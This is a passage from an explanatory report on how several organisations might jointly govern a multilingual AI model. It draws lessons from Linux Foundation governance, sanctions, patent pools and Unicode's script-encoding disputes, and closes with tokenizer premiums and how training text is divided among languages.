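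The eight face some checks. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, members at every level can join the working groups, and a rejected project can go elsewhere. The eight also can't tell MCP's maintainers how to design the protocol. But a company can no longer get a top seat just by paying, because the companies that arrived first hold them. The founders of a shared model could avoid this by making top seats expire, or by letting the other members elect who fills some of them.

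Separating the money from the technical work would also be harder for a model. A kernel maintainer can accept a patch without asking the board for money, but training a model on more text takes computing time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token, so another trillion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²³ calculations for a model with 70 billion weights. On processors that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, that is roughly 290,000 processor-hours, or about $580,000 at $2 an hour. If the ministry in the earlier example wanted that much extra text in its language, the technical committee could agree and the board could still refuse to pay. It would be better for the board to set a total computing budget in advance and let the technical committee decide how to spend it.

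### Why companies give up formal control

Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, using the projects' pitches, blog posts, a questionnaire and interviews. Companies moved projects to open governance largely to serve other goals, such as attracting outside developers, cutting their own development costs and influencing industry standards. Open governance would help attract outside developers because rivals have less reason to fear contributing to a project if the company that donated it can't change the rules alone. Individual developers inside the companies often pushed for the donation.

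But moving a project to a foundation does not always increase contributions. Osborne cites research by Yue and Nagle on PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, after Meta handed its governance to the Linux Foundation. Chip makers contributed more, Meta contributed significantly less, and contributions from cloud providers and application developers did not change. Neutral governance seems to have reassured the companies whose products had to work with PyTorch, but total activity did not rise. In OpenStack, a set of programs for running data centres that also has a foundation, about 10% of companies made 80% of the code changes.

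### When the law decides who may take part

On 18 October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior developers, submitted a patch that removed about a dozen people from the list of maintainers. Most had Russian email addresses. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Torvalds accepted the patch with no prior public discussion, and the people removed did not know exactly what they had to document.

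When other developers objected, Torvalds refused to reverse the change. He mentioned the sanctions on Russia, but also dismissed many of the critics as Russian trolls and brought up his own Finnish background. James Bottomley, another kernel maintainer, gave a clearer account, apologising for how his colleagues had handled the matter and summarising the legal advice. By his account, Russian nationality alone did not disqualify anyone, but people could not remain on the list of maintainers if their employer was on the US Treasury's list of sanctioned organisations, or was owned or controlled by an organisation on it.

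US sanctions law prohibits people and companies in the United States from most dealings with listed organisations, and the lawyers judged that working with those organisations' employees as maintainers carried too much risk. The Linux Foundation is an Oregon non-profit that employs both Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman, and much of the kernel's infrastructure is in the United States. Separating the board from the code offered no protection, because the law applied to the maintainers as well. The foundation's bylaws entitle corporate members to notice and a hearing before expulsion, but the removed developers, as maintainers, had no such right.

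The Russian developers could still download, run and alter Linux, and their earlier contributions stayed in it, but they lost their authority over the next version. A partner in Project Tapestry would be in a similar position if the coordinator were an American organisation and the partner appeared on the sanctions list. The partner could keep its copy of the base model, but the coordinator would probably have to stop accepting its weight deltas and perhaps stop sending it new versions.

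Moving the coordinator to another country would only partly help. RISC-V, a shared design for computer chips, moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2020 over worries about American trade restrictions. But Switzerland imposes sanctions too, and American members must obey American law wherever the organisation is based. US export controls interfere less with open projects than the Treasury's sanctions do, because they largely exempt published technology. Huawei, which is subject to strict export controls, joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a Gold member in February 2026. The ten organisations should at least agree beforehand on who interprets a legal order, what explanation a removed partner gets, and what that partner may keep.

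### Who would own the weights?

The kernel's licence works because the law clearly recognises copyright in code, but that protection may not extend to weights. Copyright generally protects human creative choices, and although people choose the data and the settings, a computer calculates the weights. The release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, leaves open whether anyone can legally control a model's weights after sharing them.

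Contracts can fill part of the gap. The rules in one model licence in the ScanCode LicenseDB are both terms of an agreement and conditions of a licence, so they are meant to work as either. The licence also defines modifying a model to include training it further or combining it with another, which would cover merging weight deltas.

But a contract binds only the parties that agree to it. Suppose the ten organisations promise not to release the weights until testing is complete, and one of them leaks a copy. The other nine can sue that partner for breaking its promise, but without copyright they may have little legal recourse against a stranger who downloads the leaked copy, because the stranger promised nothing. A rule that everyone who improves the model must share the result would have the same weakness.

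Leaving ownership with each contributor, as the kernel does, also works badly for a merged model. If a partner could withdraw permission to use its delta, the others might have to retrain from an earlier version. It would be safer for every partner to grant a permanent licence when it submits a delta, and for one body, like the IETF Trust, to hold whatever rights exist in the merged weights. That body should also own the model's name. Trademark protection does not depend on whether weights have copyright, so the owners could stop a company from selling an altered copy under the same name, even if they could not prevent the changes.

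Patents are a separate risk because training or running the model might use a method someone else has patented. On 8 April 2026, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft announced the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL, 2026), whose members license patents on foundation models to each other. Block, Figma, eBay and TD Bank brought the membership to nine. Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties, with discounts for smaller companies. The licence covers foundation models and the software behind them, including training software, but not hardware, user applications or versions of a model for a specific field (Scherer, 2026, *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*).

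Scherer reports an estimate that IBM holds 60.2% of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 31.7% and Anthropic 0.3%. Every founding company still has a seat on the board. A company with few patents gets more from the arrangement than it contributes, but the arrangement's value depends largely on IBM and Microsoft staying. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had not joined by mid-April, so it did not cover their patents.

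SAIL would give a shared model less protection from patent claims than W3C's policy gives a web standard. W3C's promise covers everyone who implements the standard, but SAIL's licence covers only members, who cannot transfer or sublicense it, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). If all ten organisations had to join separately, together they would pay up to $250,000 a year, and a hospital that downloaded their model would still need to consider its own exposure to patent claims. Organisations on certain US restricted lists cannot join at all. The owners could add a promise like W3C's to their own agreement, which would at least commit each partner to license its relevant patents to everyone who used the model.

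### When one member supplies the computers

If Google left Unicode, the remaining members would lose money and expertise, but they could still assign a number to a new character. A model is different because the next version may need tens of thousands of expensive processors. Suppose ten organisations have one vote each, and a training run costs $100 million. One company supplies $90 million of that in computing time, and the other nine contribute about $1.1 million each. The group votes nine to one for a model the company does not want. If the company then withdraws its computers, the others have to find about $11 million each, ten times as much as before, so in practice the company has a veto.

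Nvidia is in this position in the Nemotron Coalition, and the PyTorch case suggests that even a willing donor may do less once it gives up formal control. Other developers could make up for some of Meta's missing work on PyTorch by writing code, but they could not replace missing processors that way.

The nine could protect themselves by getting a binding commitment for the whole training run before anyone votes on what to train. They could also ask for money instead of computing time and rent from someone else, although a company that makes or owns processors can offer its own computing time much more cheaply. And they should keep regular copies of the full training state, including both the weights and the optimiser's records of recent adjustments, so that another data centre could resume the run if the first one stopped. The company would probably want something in return, such as early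 access or a guaranteed seat on the board. That may be reasonable if the seat does not also let it choose the training data.

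## How did Unicode settle disputes over how a language is written?

Companies hold most of the votes at the Unicode Consortium, but governments can also influence its character set. The Consortium keeps the set identical to that of an international standard, ISO/IEC 10646, and countries vote on that standard through their national standards bodies. A government that has never paid Unicode's dues can therefore still object to how its script is treated, though the success of such objections has depended mostly on their timing.

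### Two standards, one set of characters

An ISO subcommittee, SC 2, maintains ISO/IEC 10646. It had 25 voting national bodies and 24 observers at the time of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2's *SC 2 Business Plan 2021* (2022). It also invited a few guests from developing countries that were not members but had expertise in a script. Experts discuss proposals in a working group, WG 2, and SC 2 makes the decisions.

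When the two projects merged in the early 1990s, Unicode had to move or remove a few characters it had already published, according to the Unicode Consortium's own history. Since then, Unicode has sometimes published an urgent character a little before ISO. In 2010, for example, it published the Indian rupee sign after ISO's members had approved it but before ISO published it.

The national bodies have power over characters that are still in draft. India's standards body wanted more time to review Chisoi, a script for the Kurmali language of eastern India, and China's wanted a new name for the characters of Small Seal, an ancient Chinese script. WG 2 agreed to both requests at SC 2's June 2026 meetings in Paris (Anderson, 2026, *IR report from ISO/IEC JTC1 SC2 and WG2 meeting June 22-26, 2026*). In July, with Unicode 18.0 due in September, Unicode's technical committee removed 40 Chisoi characters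 and renamed 11,328 Small Seal characters (Unicode Consortium, 2026, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 188*). It removed the Chisoi characters even though Ken Whistler, one of the editors, called such late removals "highly disruptive" because many data files were ready.

Serbia was less successful with older standards. Since 2020 it had been asking for ten of them to name Serbian as a language of the Republic of Serbia, which would have changed only a label and no characters. SC 2 answered in Paris that it no longer updates those standards and recommended that software makers use the current one.

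The two bodies also overlap more than the voting rules suggest. Countries can stop a character, but people who work with Unicode do much of the drafting. Michel Suignard edits the ISO standard and runs WG 2, and he also prepares Unicode's charts. Peter Constable, who chairs Unicode's technical committee, is SC 2's liaison to Unicode. In Paris, China suggested that it could nominate a successor to Suignard, assuming he would soon retire. He said he had no plans to retire, and SC 2's members reappointed him.

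### The proposed maintenance agency

WG 2 meets only once a year, which makes it hard to keep the two standards synchronised. *Proposed draft Terms of Reference for ISO/IEC 10646/MA, Revision 2* (Constable, 2025) therefore suggests handing the character set to a small maintenance agency with seven voters. Unicode and the Ideographic Research Group (IRG), which specialises in Chinese characters, would each appoint two, and SC 2's national bodies would elect the other three. The seven would decide character by character instead of waiting for a ballot on a whole edition. National bodies would normally get four months to comment on new characters, or six weeks in urgent cases.

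Constable reasoned that the voters should not represent particular scripts or regions. They would check that the right experts had been consulted, and beyond a certain size, a larger group would do this more slowly and no better. But under this plan, a country whose script was in dispute would probably have no vote of its own, and the three voters elected jointly by all the countries could not have blocked anything.

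By October the plan had changed, and Constable and Leroy (2025) supported a "bicameral" version in *Response to MA Position Statements, and Additional Comments on Proposed Draft ToR*. Every voting national body could appoint a representative, and both that group and Unicode would have to agree to a change. China and India questioned how much weight this gave Unicode, while Canada supported the model. Constable and Leroy replied that the two sides had worked this way in practice since about 1990. India also wanted the representatives to vote on changes that the draft treated as merely informative, because a new heading or name can have political meaning.

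The agency doesn't exist yet. In June 2026 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2 (2026) extended the group studying it until the 2027 meeting and planned a consultation ballot on the draft rules. If the bicameral version goes ahead, either side could block a change. A deadlock is tolerable for a character set because existing characters keep working and only the people waiting for new ones suffer.

### One number, several shapes

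Chinese, Japanese and Korean share thousands of characters that originated in China. Unicode gives each shared character one code point, even where the countries print it differently. This policy, called Han unification, saved many code points when Unicode's designers planned to fit all the world's writing into 65,536 of them. The first unified set had 20,902 characters.

Unicode gives 骨, "bone", a single code point, 9AA8, although its shape varies by region. In mainland China, the small corner inside the top part sits on the left, while in Japan and Taiwan it sits on the right. Taiwan's official form also has slanting strokes in the lower part where Japan's are level. A text file stores the same number in all three cases, and the reader's font determines the shape. If a phone falls back on a Chinese font, it will display a Japanese sentence with the Chinese form. Most readers can still recognise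 the word, but the shape may be wrong in somebody's name.

In the 1990s, Japanese critics objected that American companies were deciding which Chinese and Japanese characters counted as the same. Scholars needed to show the Chinese and Japanese forms of a character side by side, and plain text could no longer do that. TRON, a Japanese computing project, developed an encoding that kept the countries' characters separate. The best argument for unifying the characters is that one search can find a word in every country's text, just as a search for "a" finds it in any typeface. Chinese standards experts had also worked on a unified set of their own, so the idea wasn't purely American. A joint group that included Japanese and Korean experts combined the Chinese set with Unicode's.

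WG 2 made this cooperation permanent in May 1993 by setting up the group now called the IRG. The first edition of the ISO standard came out the same month, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. The IRG also includes participants with no national vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2's *SC 2 Business Plan 2023* (2024) lists industry associations from Taiwan and Hong Kong as liaisons and Macao as a guest.

A rule called source separation protected older text. If a country's existing standard had given two forms different numbers, the first unified set kept them separate. Japan's standard had six forms of the character for "sword", so Unicode has six, and a Japanese file can be converted to Unicode and back without losing anything. The rule did not apply to later additions, because each new national list could have added more duplicates.

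For other differences, Unicode has variation sequences, in which an invisible code after a character can select a particular shape. The Japanese places Katsushika and Katsuragi officially use different forms of the same character, and a variation sequence can preserve the difference in plain text if the software and the font support it. Unicode's charts for these characters also show the forms that different countries use. In April 2026, the Unicode Consortium's technical committee changed Vietnam's form of one character at the country's request, using a font that Vietnam supplied.

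Unicode kept unification, but each country got a way to preserve its own character shapes. The countries concerned had standards bodies, computer industries and existing character sets, and their experts were involved before the first edition came out.

### Khmer

Khmer, the script of Cambodia, places the second consonant of a cluster beneath the first, usually in a different shape. Cambodians call the lower sign a *coeng*, which means leg or foot. An encoding can give each of these subscripts its own number, so that a K with another K beneath it takes two numbers (K, subscript K). Or it can use an invisible sign, COENG, that makes the software put the next consonant underneath, so that the same cluster takes three (K, COENG, K). Software for Indian scripts already used the second method, which experts call the virama model, after the Indian sign that silences a vowel.

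In 1998, experts working on the ISO standard chose the virama model for Khmer, mainly because programmers already knew it and it would be easy to implement. ISO published the result in 2000.

Several people had warned that Cambodia should be consulted first. *Response to WG2 Document N2385, 2001-10-11* (2001), by the Cambodian Committee for Standardization of Khmer Characters in Computers, reproduces an August 1997 email from Glenn Adams, who was coordinating the Khmer work for Unicode. Adams did not want to go ahead with the Indian approach without a Cambodian authority taking part, and wrote that an official or semi-official paper from Cambodia would persuade him either way. At a WG 2 meeting in London in 1998, Takayuki Sato asked why it was so difficult to send a note to an expert in Cambodia. Mike Ksar replied that "WG 2 has the expertise" and did not usually go to governments. Israel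 and Sweden approved the draft on condition that the countries concerned also approved it.

Cambodia objected in May 2001. That October, the Committee for Standardization of Khmer Characters in Computers submitted a formal paper, *Cambodian official objection to the existing Khmer block in UCS* (2001), asking ISO to withdraw and replace the whole Khmer table. Cambodia's standards bureau had belonged to ISO since 1995, and by its account nobody had ever contacted it about the script. As a subscriber member, it had no vote, so even if ISO had written to it, it could have commented on the draft but not blocked it.

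#### Who had been consulted?

Bauhahn and Everson (2001) replied in *Response to Cambodian official objection to Khmer block (N2380)* that they had tried hard to involve Cambodians. Maurice Bauhahn had made early Khmer fonts and had originally wanted separate subscripts too. Michael Everson represented Ireland in WG 2. They described UNESCO conferences in Phnom Penh and Bangkok, a team of typists who entered the entire standard Khmer dictionary to look for unusual characters, and a panel of leading Khmer linguists. The panel's written recommendations did not mention the virama model, but Bauhahn and Everson recalled that its members had accepted either model in conversation. *On the suitability of the COENG encoding model for Khmer* (Everson, 2002) later named nine scholars on the panel and gave dates for five meetings in 1996.

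*On the unsuitability of the “COENG encoding model” for Khmer* (2002), by the Cambodian Committee for Standardization of Khmer Characters in Computers, replied that the panel had no mandate to speak for the country and that the panel's report had called itself insufficient. The same report listed the subscripts separately among the characters that needed encoding. Bauhahn and Everson clearly consulted Cambodians, and their effort seems to have been sincere. But the written evidence favours Cambodia, and nobody can now check what the linguists agreed to in conversation.

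#### Which model was better?

Cambodia's best technical argument was that S followed by L and S with L beneath it can spell different words with different pronunciations. A computer cannot tell from the surrounding letters which one the writer means, so the stored text has to record the difference. Cambodia argued that the ordinary L and the subscript L are therefore different characters and should have different numbers. Khmer also has no visible sign that does the job of the Indian virama, so the designers had to invent one. Tibetan, which stacks its consonants similarly, already had separate numbers for its subscripts.

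Bauhahn and Everson's strongest reply was that nobody had a complete list of the subscripts. They had already found five vowels in subscript form, as well as all ten digits, which Khmer uses in lunar dates. One invisible sign covers every case, including those nobody has found yet. Cambodia answered that ISO could add missing subscripts later, which is true, but each addition would take time. Bauhahn and Everson also pointed out that the subscripts for T and D look identical. Typists who have to enter the full letter are more likely to choose the right one, which matters for searching and sorting.

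Both sides also made weaker arguments. Bauhahn and Everson thought that separate subscripts would crowd the keyboard, with about 190 characters for 49 keys. Cambodia pointed out that keyboard software can turn any combination of keys into any sequence of numbers. Cambodia, in turn, complained that the virama model made files about 20% larger. Everson put the figure at 12% and noted that the price of a megabyte of disk space had fallen from $5 to less than a cent since 1991.

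Everson conceded that either model "could have been used, in principle", so the remaining objection was the disruption of changing models. Companies had started building Khmer software, and Everson feared that a reversal would encourage people to reopen the encodings of related scripts. Bauhahn and Everson also cited an earlier replacement of Korean characters, which they said people generally regarded as a mistake. Cambodia thought its case would set no precedent, because other communities had approved their encodings. Cambodia's answer was good in principle, but it would have led to arguments over which communities had really approved.

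Adding the subscripts alongside the existing sign would not have worked either. Every word with a subscript could then have been stored in two ways, and a search for one would have missed the other unless the software treated them as equivalent.

#### The outcome

WG 2 unanimously rejected Cambodia's appeal, according to Bauhahn's account on the khmerfonts.info page *Remaining Issues with Khmer Unicode*. Cambodia could still have adopted its own incompatible standard. On 7 May 2002 its committee decided "with regret" to accept Unicode's, because more delay, or software that worked nowhere else, would have done the country too much harm.

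*Cambodian stance regarding Khmer code table in Unicode 3.2* (2002), by the Cambodian Committee for Standardization of Khmer Characters in Computers, reports the decision and points from a letter by Unicode's president, Mark Davis. Davis acknowledged that the model conflicted with how Cambodians perceive and teach their script, that some encoded characters were clear mistakes, and that other characters were missing. He also regretted that "insufficient efforts were made to maintain full communication and consultation" with Cambodia. This is hard to reconcile with Bauhahn and Everson's statement that every attempt had been made to include all interested parties.

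Cambodia did get some changes. Unicode 3.2 listed the sequence for each subscript, explained the approach and discouraged using five characters. A full set of lunar dates would follow. Cambodia also proposed that Unicode and WG 2 send every future proposal to the relevant national body as soon as it arrived, and circulate that body's position before any vote.

Stability decided the matter in 2002. By then, even a better encoding model might not have been worth the damage to existing software, so Unicode's refusal was defensible. But in 1998 there was much less to protect, and Cambodia's absence mattered more. An official paper might well have changed the result, since the coordinator of the work had written that one would persuade him. Or Everson might have persuaded Cambodia's officials instead. Either way, Cambodia would have made its case while it could still win. The owners of a shared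 AI model could easily repeat the mistake of hearing objections too late when they choose a tokenizer.

### Zawgyi, the rival encoding in Myanmar

In Myanmar, most people used an encoding incompatible with Unicode for more than a decade. Unicode had included Burmese since 1999, but the script needs software that can reorder and stack letters, and for years common systems such as Windows XP could not do this for Burmese. A font called Zawgyi, which appeared in the mid-2000s, avoided the problem by giving numbers to ready-made shapes, so a program could display Burmese by printing one shape after another. When mobile phones became affordable around 2014, millions of people bought their first one with Zawgyi already installed.

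Unicode probably made things worse in 2008, when it changed its model for Burmese by adding separate code points for several signs. The new model was better, but older Unicode text needed converting, and people who were happy with Zawgyi had another reason not to switch.

Zawgyi reused numbers that had other meanings in Unicode. For example, 1039 is a visible mark that silences a vowel in Zawgyi, but in Unicode it is an invisible instruction to put the next consonant underneath, like Khmer's COENG. The Burmese word for Myanmar contains an N, the silencing mark and an M, so a Unicode phone that received the word in Zawgyi would put the M under the N. Longer messages could be unreadable. Zawgyi also allowed several ways of storing a word that looked the same on the screen, so searches missed results. In 2018 Facebook, the main source of news for many people in Myanmar, acknowledged that Zawgyi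 made it harder to detect hate speech automatically.

Zawgyi, Unicode's rival in Myanmar, spread because Unicode did not work for Burmese speakers in practice. Speakers of the country's smaller languages suffered most from Zawgyi's spread. It used some of Unicode's numbers for Shan letters to store wider and narrower versions of a Burmese stroke, so people could not write Shan properly with it.

Myanmar's government set the national switch to Unicode for 1 October 2019. By then, ordinary phones could display Unicode Burmese, and Google had released a converter and software that estimated a text's encoding from patterns in it. Facebook checked which encoding a reader's phone used and converted posts automatically, so friends could switch at different times and still read each other's messages. Government offices, mobile operators and news sites switched together, which gave everyone else a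 reason to follow.

### Volunteers and the queue

Cambodia had a government to object on its behalf, but many smaller communities depend on volunteers to write a proposal, which has to include evidence of how people use the script, names for the characters and usually a font. The Script Encoding Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, has helped communities with these proposals since 2002. Anderson, who founded it, now works on script proposals for Unicode and reports on the ISO meetings.

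The committee's discussions in July 2026 show what it checks before it accepts such a proposal. Constable asked whether Koré Sébèli, a recently invented West African script, might still be changing, since an encoding would freeze it. Roozbeh Pournader, a specialist in script encoding, replied that the test was whether enough people used the script to need it on computers, and saw no sign of competing versions. The committee still put off the decision because the character names needed revision. Two other new African scripts had to wait until their supporters had resolved intellectual property questions. In one case, the inventor of the letters had agreed to provide a font, but someone else had invented the digits.

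Characters can still wait for a release after Unicode accepts them. Many were not on the preliminary list for Unicode 19.0 because nobody was sure that the working groups would have time for them. The committee considers how difficult the work is, how long a script has waited and whether the need is urgent, as it is with currency signs. It also moved scripts from India forward to leave more time for comments. Unicode has room for about 1.1 million code points and has given characters to less than a sixth of them, but it is short of people who know both a script and how to encode it.

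### Historical Bangla

Unicode has plenty of unused numbers to assign to characters, so it can often settle a dispute by adding new ones. *Devanagari specific Jihvamulia and Upadhmaniya* (Kučera, 2026) describes a small example. Two existing signs followed the conventions of the Bengali script and did not suit Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Unicode added two new signs for Devanagari and left the old ones unchanged.

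The committee took a similar approach to historical Bangla in April. The Bengali script uses one letter for both B and V, which causes no trouble in Bengali, but Sanskrit texts need to distinguish the sounds. Rajan and Chakraborty (2022) gave this reason for requesting a second B in *Revised Proposal to Encode Alternate BA for the Bengali Language*. In *Proposal to encode Bengali Sign Combining Anusvara Above*, Kučera and Li (2024) asked for a nasal sign they had found in manuscripts. Scholars needed these characters but ordinary Bengali did not, so the questions were where to put them and what to call them.

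Unicode had first planned to put both characters among the ordinary Bengali ones, and had renamed the second B from "alternate BA" to "Sanskrit BA". In April the committee moved both to a new block for historical characters and renamed the letter "alternate *bargiya* BA", after its Bengali name. This kept the characters available to scholars but out of the main Bengali chart. The change required only five small tasks, such as updating the charts and data files, because Unicode had not yet released the characters. After their release, Unicode's stability policy would have prevented the committee from moving or renaming them.

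Bangladesh has been much less successful with three letters that were already in the standard. Each can be stored either as one number or as two, one for a basic letter and one for a dot. When software converts text to Unicode's standard form, it always produces the two-number version. *Proposal for changing the Composition-Exclusions of Bangla Characters (Bengali)* (Rashid) asked on behalf of Bangladesh's government for the conversion to keep the single numbers. Unicode would have to change the result of a conversion that software everywhere already performs, and it has promised to keep that result stable. Adding characters would not help, because both versions already exist. In March 2023, *Public Comment* (Haque, 2023) still described the treatment of these letters as a "long-standing concern", this time to the organisation that manages internet domain names.

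At the April meeting, Constable told members that anyone who wants to change how existing characters work must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Asmus Freytag, another long-standing member, added that the risks and the evidence needed grow with every year that people use the characters.

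## How could one model serve many languages and communities fairly?

Unicode could give Devanagari two signs without taking anything from Bengali because most of the numbers Unicode uses for characters are still free. In a shared model, by contrast, languages have to share limited space in the vocabulary, training text, the weights that store what the model learns, and testers' time. The owners can pay to expand each of these, but they still have to divide the larger total among the languages.

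### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte, the unit in which computers store text. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds it to the vocabulary as a new token. The program repeats this until the vocabulary is full. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the".

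Each entry in a tokenizer's vocabulary is chosen by frequency, so a language that makes up a tiny part of the sample gets few entries. The tokenizer can still encode text in that language, but only by splitting it into fragments.

The first sentence of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights.", takes 63 bytes in English, one for each letter, space and full stop. A tokenizer with a vocabulary built mainly from English needs 13 tokens for it, one for each of the twelve words and one for the full stop. The Amharic version has only 44 characters, but UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses three bytes for each, or 132 in total. A tokenizer with no Amharic in its vocabulary would need a token for every byte, about ten times as many tokens as for the English.

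Older tokenizers came close to this worst case. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted tokens in 27 articles of the declaration and found that Amharic needed up to 10.0 times as many as English. With OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer, the ratio was still 6.8, so a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English would take about 88 in Amharic.

At $2 per million tokens, processing a million such sentences would cost $26 in English and $176 in Amharic. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once could fit about 9,800 of the English sentences or 1,450 of the Amharic ones. Models also write one token at a time, so an answer in Amharic would take almost seven times as many steps as the same answer in English.

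A larger vocabulary would help, but every token needs a row of weights at the model's input and usually another at its output. The first version of Apertus has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, and its smaller model uses 4,096 weights per row (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The vocabulary therefore takes up about 1.1 billion of that model's 8 billion weights, and doubling it would add another 1.1 billion. In the 70-billion-weight version, the same vocabulary takes up only about 3% of the weights, so a group that can afford a large model has more room for a larger vocabulary.

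### How large the gaps are

A language's tokenization premium is the number of tokens it needs divided by the number English needs for the same content. Petrov and colleagues, who named the measure in 2023, found premiums of up to 15. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) repeated the measurement on current tokenizers, using professional translations of the same news stories.

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Google Gemma 3 | Alibaba Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Meta Llama 3 | Mistral Tekken |
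|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 2.63 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 8.50 | 14.32 |

Tokenizers tend to be more efficient for their developers' own languages. The tokenizer from Mistral, a French company, needs the fewest extra tokens for French relative to English, and the one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, needs fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. For Khmer, the worst tokenizer needs almost six times as many tokens as the best. Much of the gap between languages therefore comes from choices that developers could have made differently.

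A language's script only partly explains its tokenization premium. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) compared tokenizers on teaching material and found that Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, had the highest premium on GPT-4o's tokenizer. Bengali, which uses a different script, had a premium of 1.56 on that tokenizer and about 4.5 on those of two open-weight models.

Apertus's developers compared the fairness of four tokenizers on 55 languages using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which is zero when every language needs the same number of tokens. Mistral's Tekken had the lowest score, so they adopted it with a few changes to its special tokens. Yet Tekken needs 14.32 times as many tokens for Khmer as for English. An overall score can be good even when one language fares terribly, so the owners of a shared model should also set a limit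 for the worst case.

Even a good score for a single language can be wrong. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, one of Myanmar's smaller languages, on the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. On BERT Multilingual, an older model, Shan appears to need less than half as many tokens as English. That is probably an error of the kind Câmara describes, in which a tokenizer lowers the count by discarding whole stretches of unfamiliar script and putting a single "unknown" token in their place.

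An experiment by Serval, whose company is developing a French tokenizer, shows the competition between languages most clearly. He built several 50,000-token vocabularies from the same amount of text, changing only the proportion of French and English. Raising the French share from nothing to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. With French alone, the premium fell to about 0.75, mostly because English needed so many more tokens. Owners should therefore look at the number of tokens in each language as well as the premium.

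The first tokens a language gets in a vocabulary therefore help it far more than later ones. The ministry with four million speakers might get most of the benefit from a modest share of the vocabulary, but it has to ask for that share before training starts. When Serval used a simple method to add 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. Using those tokens would also have required retraining part of the model.

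Some researchers have tried to avoid the contest over vocabulary. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes models that read bytes directly, and another method that encodes meaningful word parts but requires a dictionary of them. Reading bytes would narrow the gap in the Amharic example, but the Amharic sentence would still be about twice as long as the English one (132 bytes against 63). It would also make the English sentence almost five times longer, which English-speaking owners would be unlikely to accept.

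### Dividing the training text

A fair tokenizer does not help much if the model then reads hardly any text in the language. Developers often decide how much of each language to include with a formula:

pᵢ = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + … + nₖ^α)

Here pᵢ is a language's share of training, nᵢ is the amount of text available in that language, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. Each language gets its share of the available text if α is 1, and all languages get the same share if α is 0. The table shows the shares for three languages in a training run of one trillion tokens.

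| Text available | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 billion tokens | 90%, each text read once | 70%, read 0.8 times | 33%, read 0.4 times |
| 90 billion tokens | 9%, read once | 22%, read 2.5 times | 33%, read 3.7 times |
| 10 billion tokens | 1%, read once | 7%, read 7.4 times | 33%, read 33 times |

With equal shares, training goes through the smallest collection 33 times and leaves out most of the largest. The model learns less from each repetition and becomes more likely to memorise passages. A value around the middle, between natural and equal shares, gives the small language seven times its natural share and reduces the large one's text by about a fifth.

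Apertus's developers set aside about 40% of the training text for languages other than English, a choice as much political as technical. In a separate decision, they kept 1,811 languages within that 40% in the same proportions as on the web, which amounts to setting α at 1.

Multilingual web text fell from about 41% of the training text in the first stage to 33% in the last, based on the amounts Hernández-Cano and colleagues list for each stage, as the developers brought in better English text and more mathematics and code. They also filtered the 20 largest languages for quality, keeping the best third and later the best tenth. To preserve the proportions between languages, they randomly removed the same share of text from the smaller languages. This seems wasteful. A language with one billion tokens of text lost two thirds of it in the early stages, and restoring that text would have added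 less than 0.005% to a run of 15 trillion tokens.

Other kinds of work reached far fewer languages than the web text did.

| Part of Apertus's development | Languages covered |
|---|---|
| Web text for base training | 1,811 |
| Examples for post-training | 149 |
| Tests of culture, knowledge and following instructions | 94 |
| Comparison of tokenizers | 55 |
| Quality filter for web text | 20 |
| Filter for toxic text | 9 |

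Apertus still covers many more languages than most open models. But its developers could say little about how well it serves most of its 1,811 languages, because over 1,600 had no examples in post-training and even more had no test. A few thousand good test questions might be more useful to a small community than a larger share of the training text, since without them nobody can tell whether the extra text helped.

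Extra text for one language doesn't always harm the others. In one trial on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the Apertus team replaced 30% of the usual training data with high-quality English educational text. The model's average score rose from 45.2% to 46.2% on English tests and from 44.3% to 44.6% on multilingual tests. Much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others, which may explain the multilingual gain. But that gain is small enough to be chance, and an average can hide a loss in a language with few questions. Ten owners could settle many arguments by running trials like this on small models and reporting the results for each language separately.

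### Values and behaviour

A model can write fluent Arabic and still give advice that few people in Cairo would give. Tapestry's partners tried to change this through training, but the AI Alliance reported little success beyond the model's survey answers.

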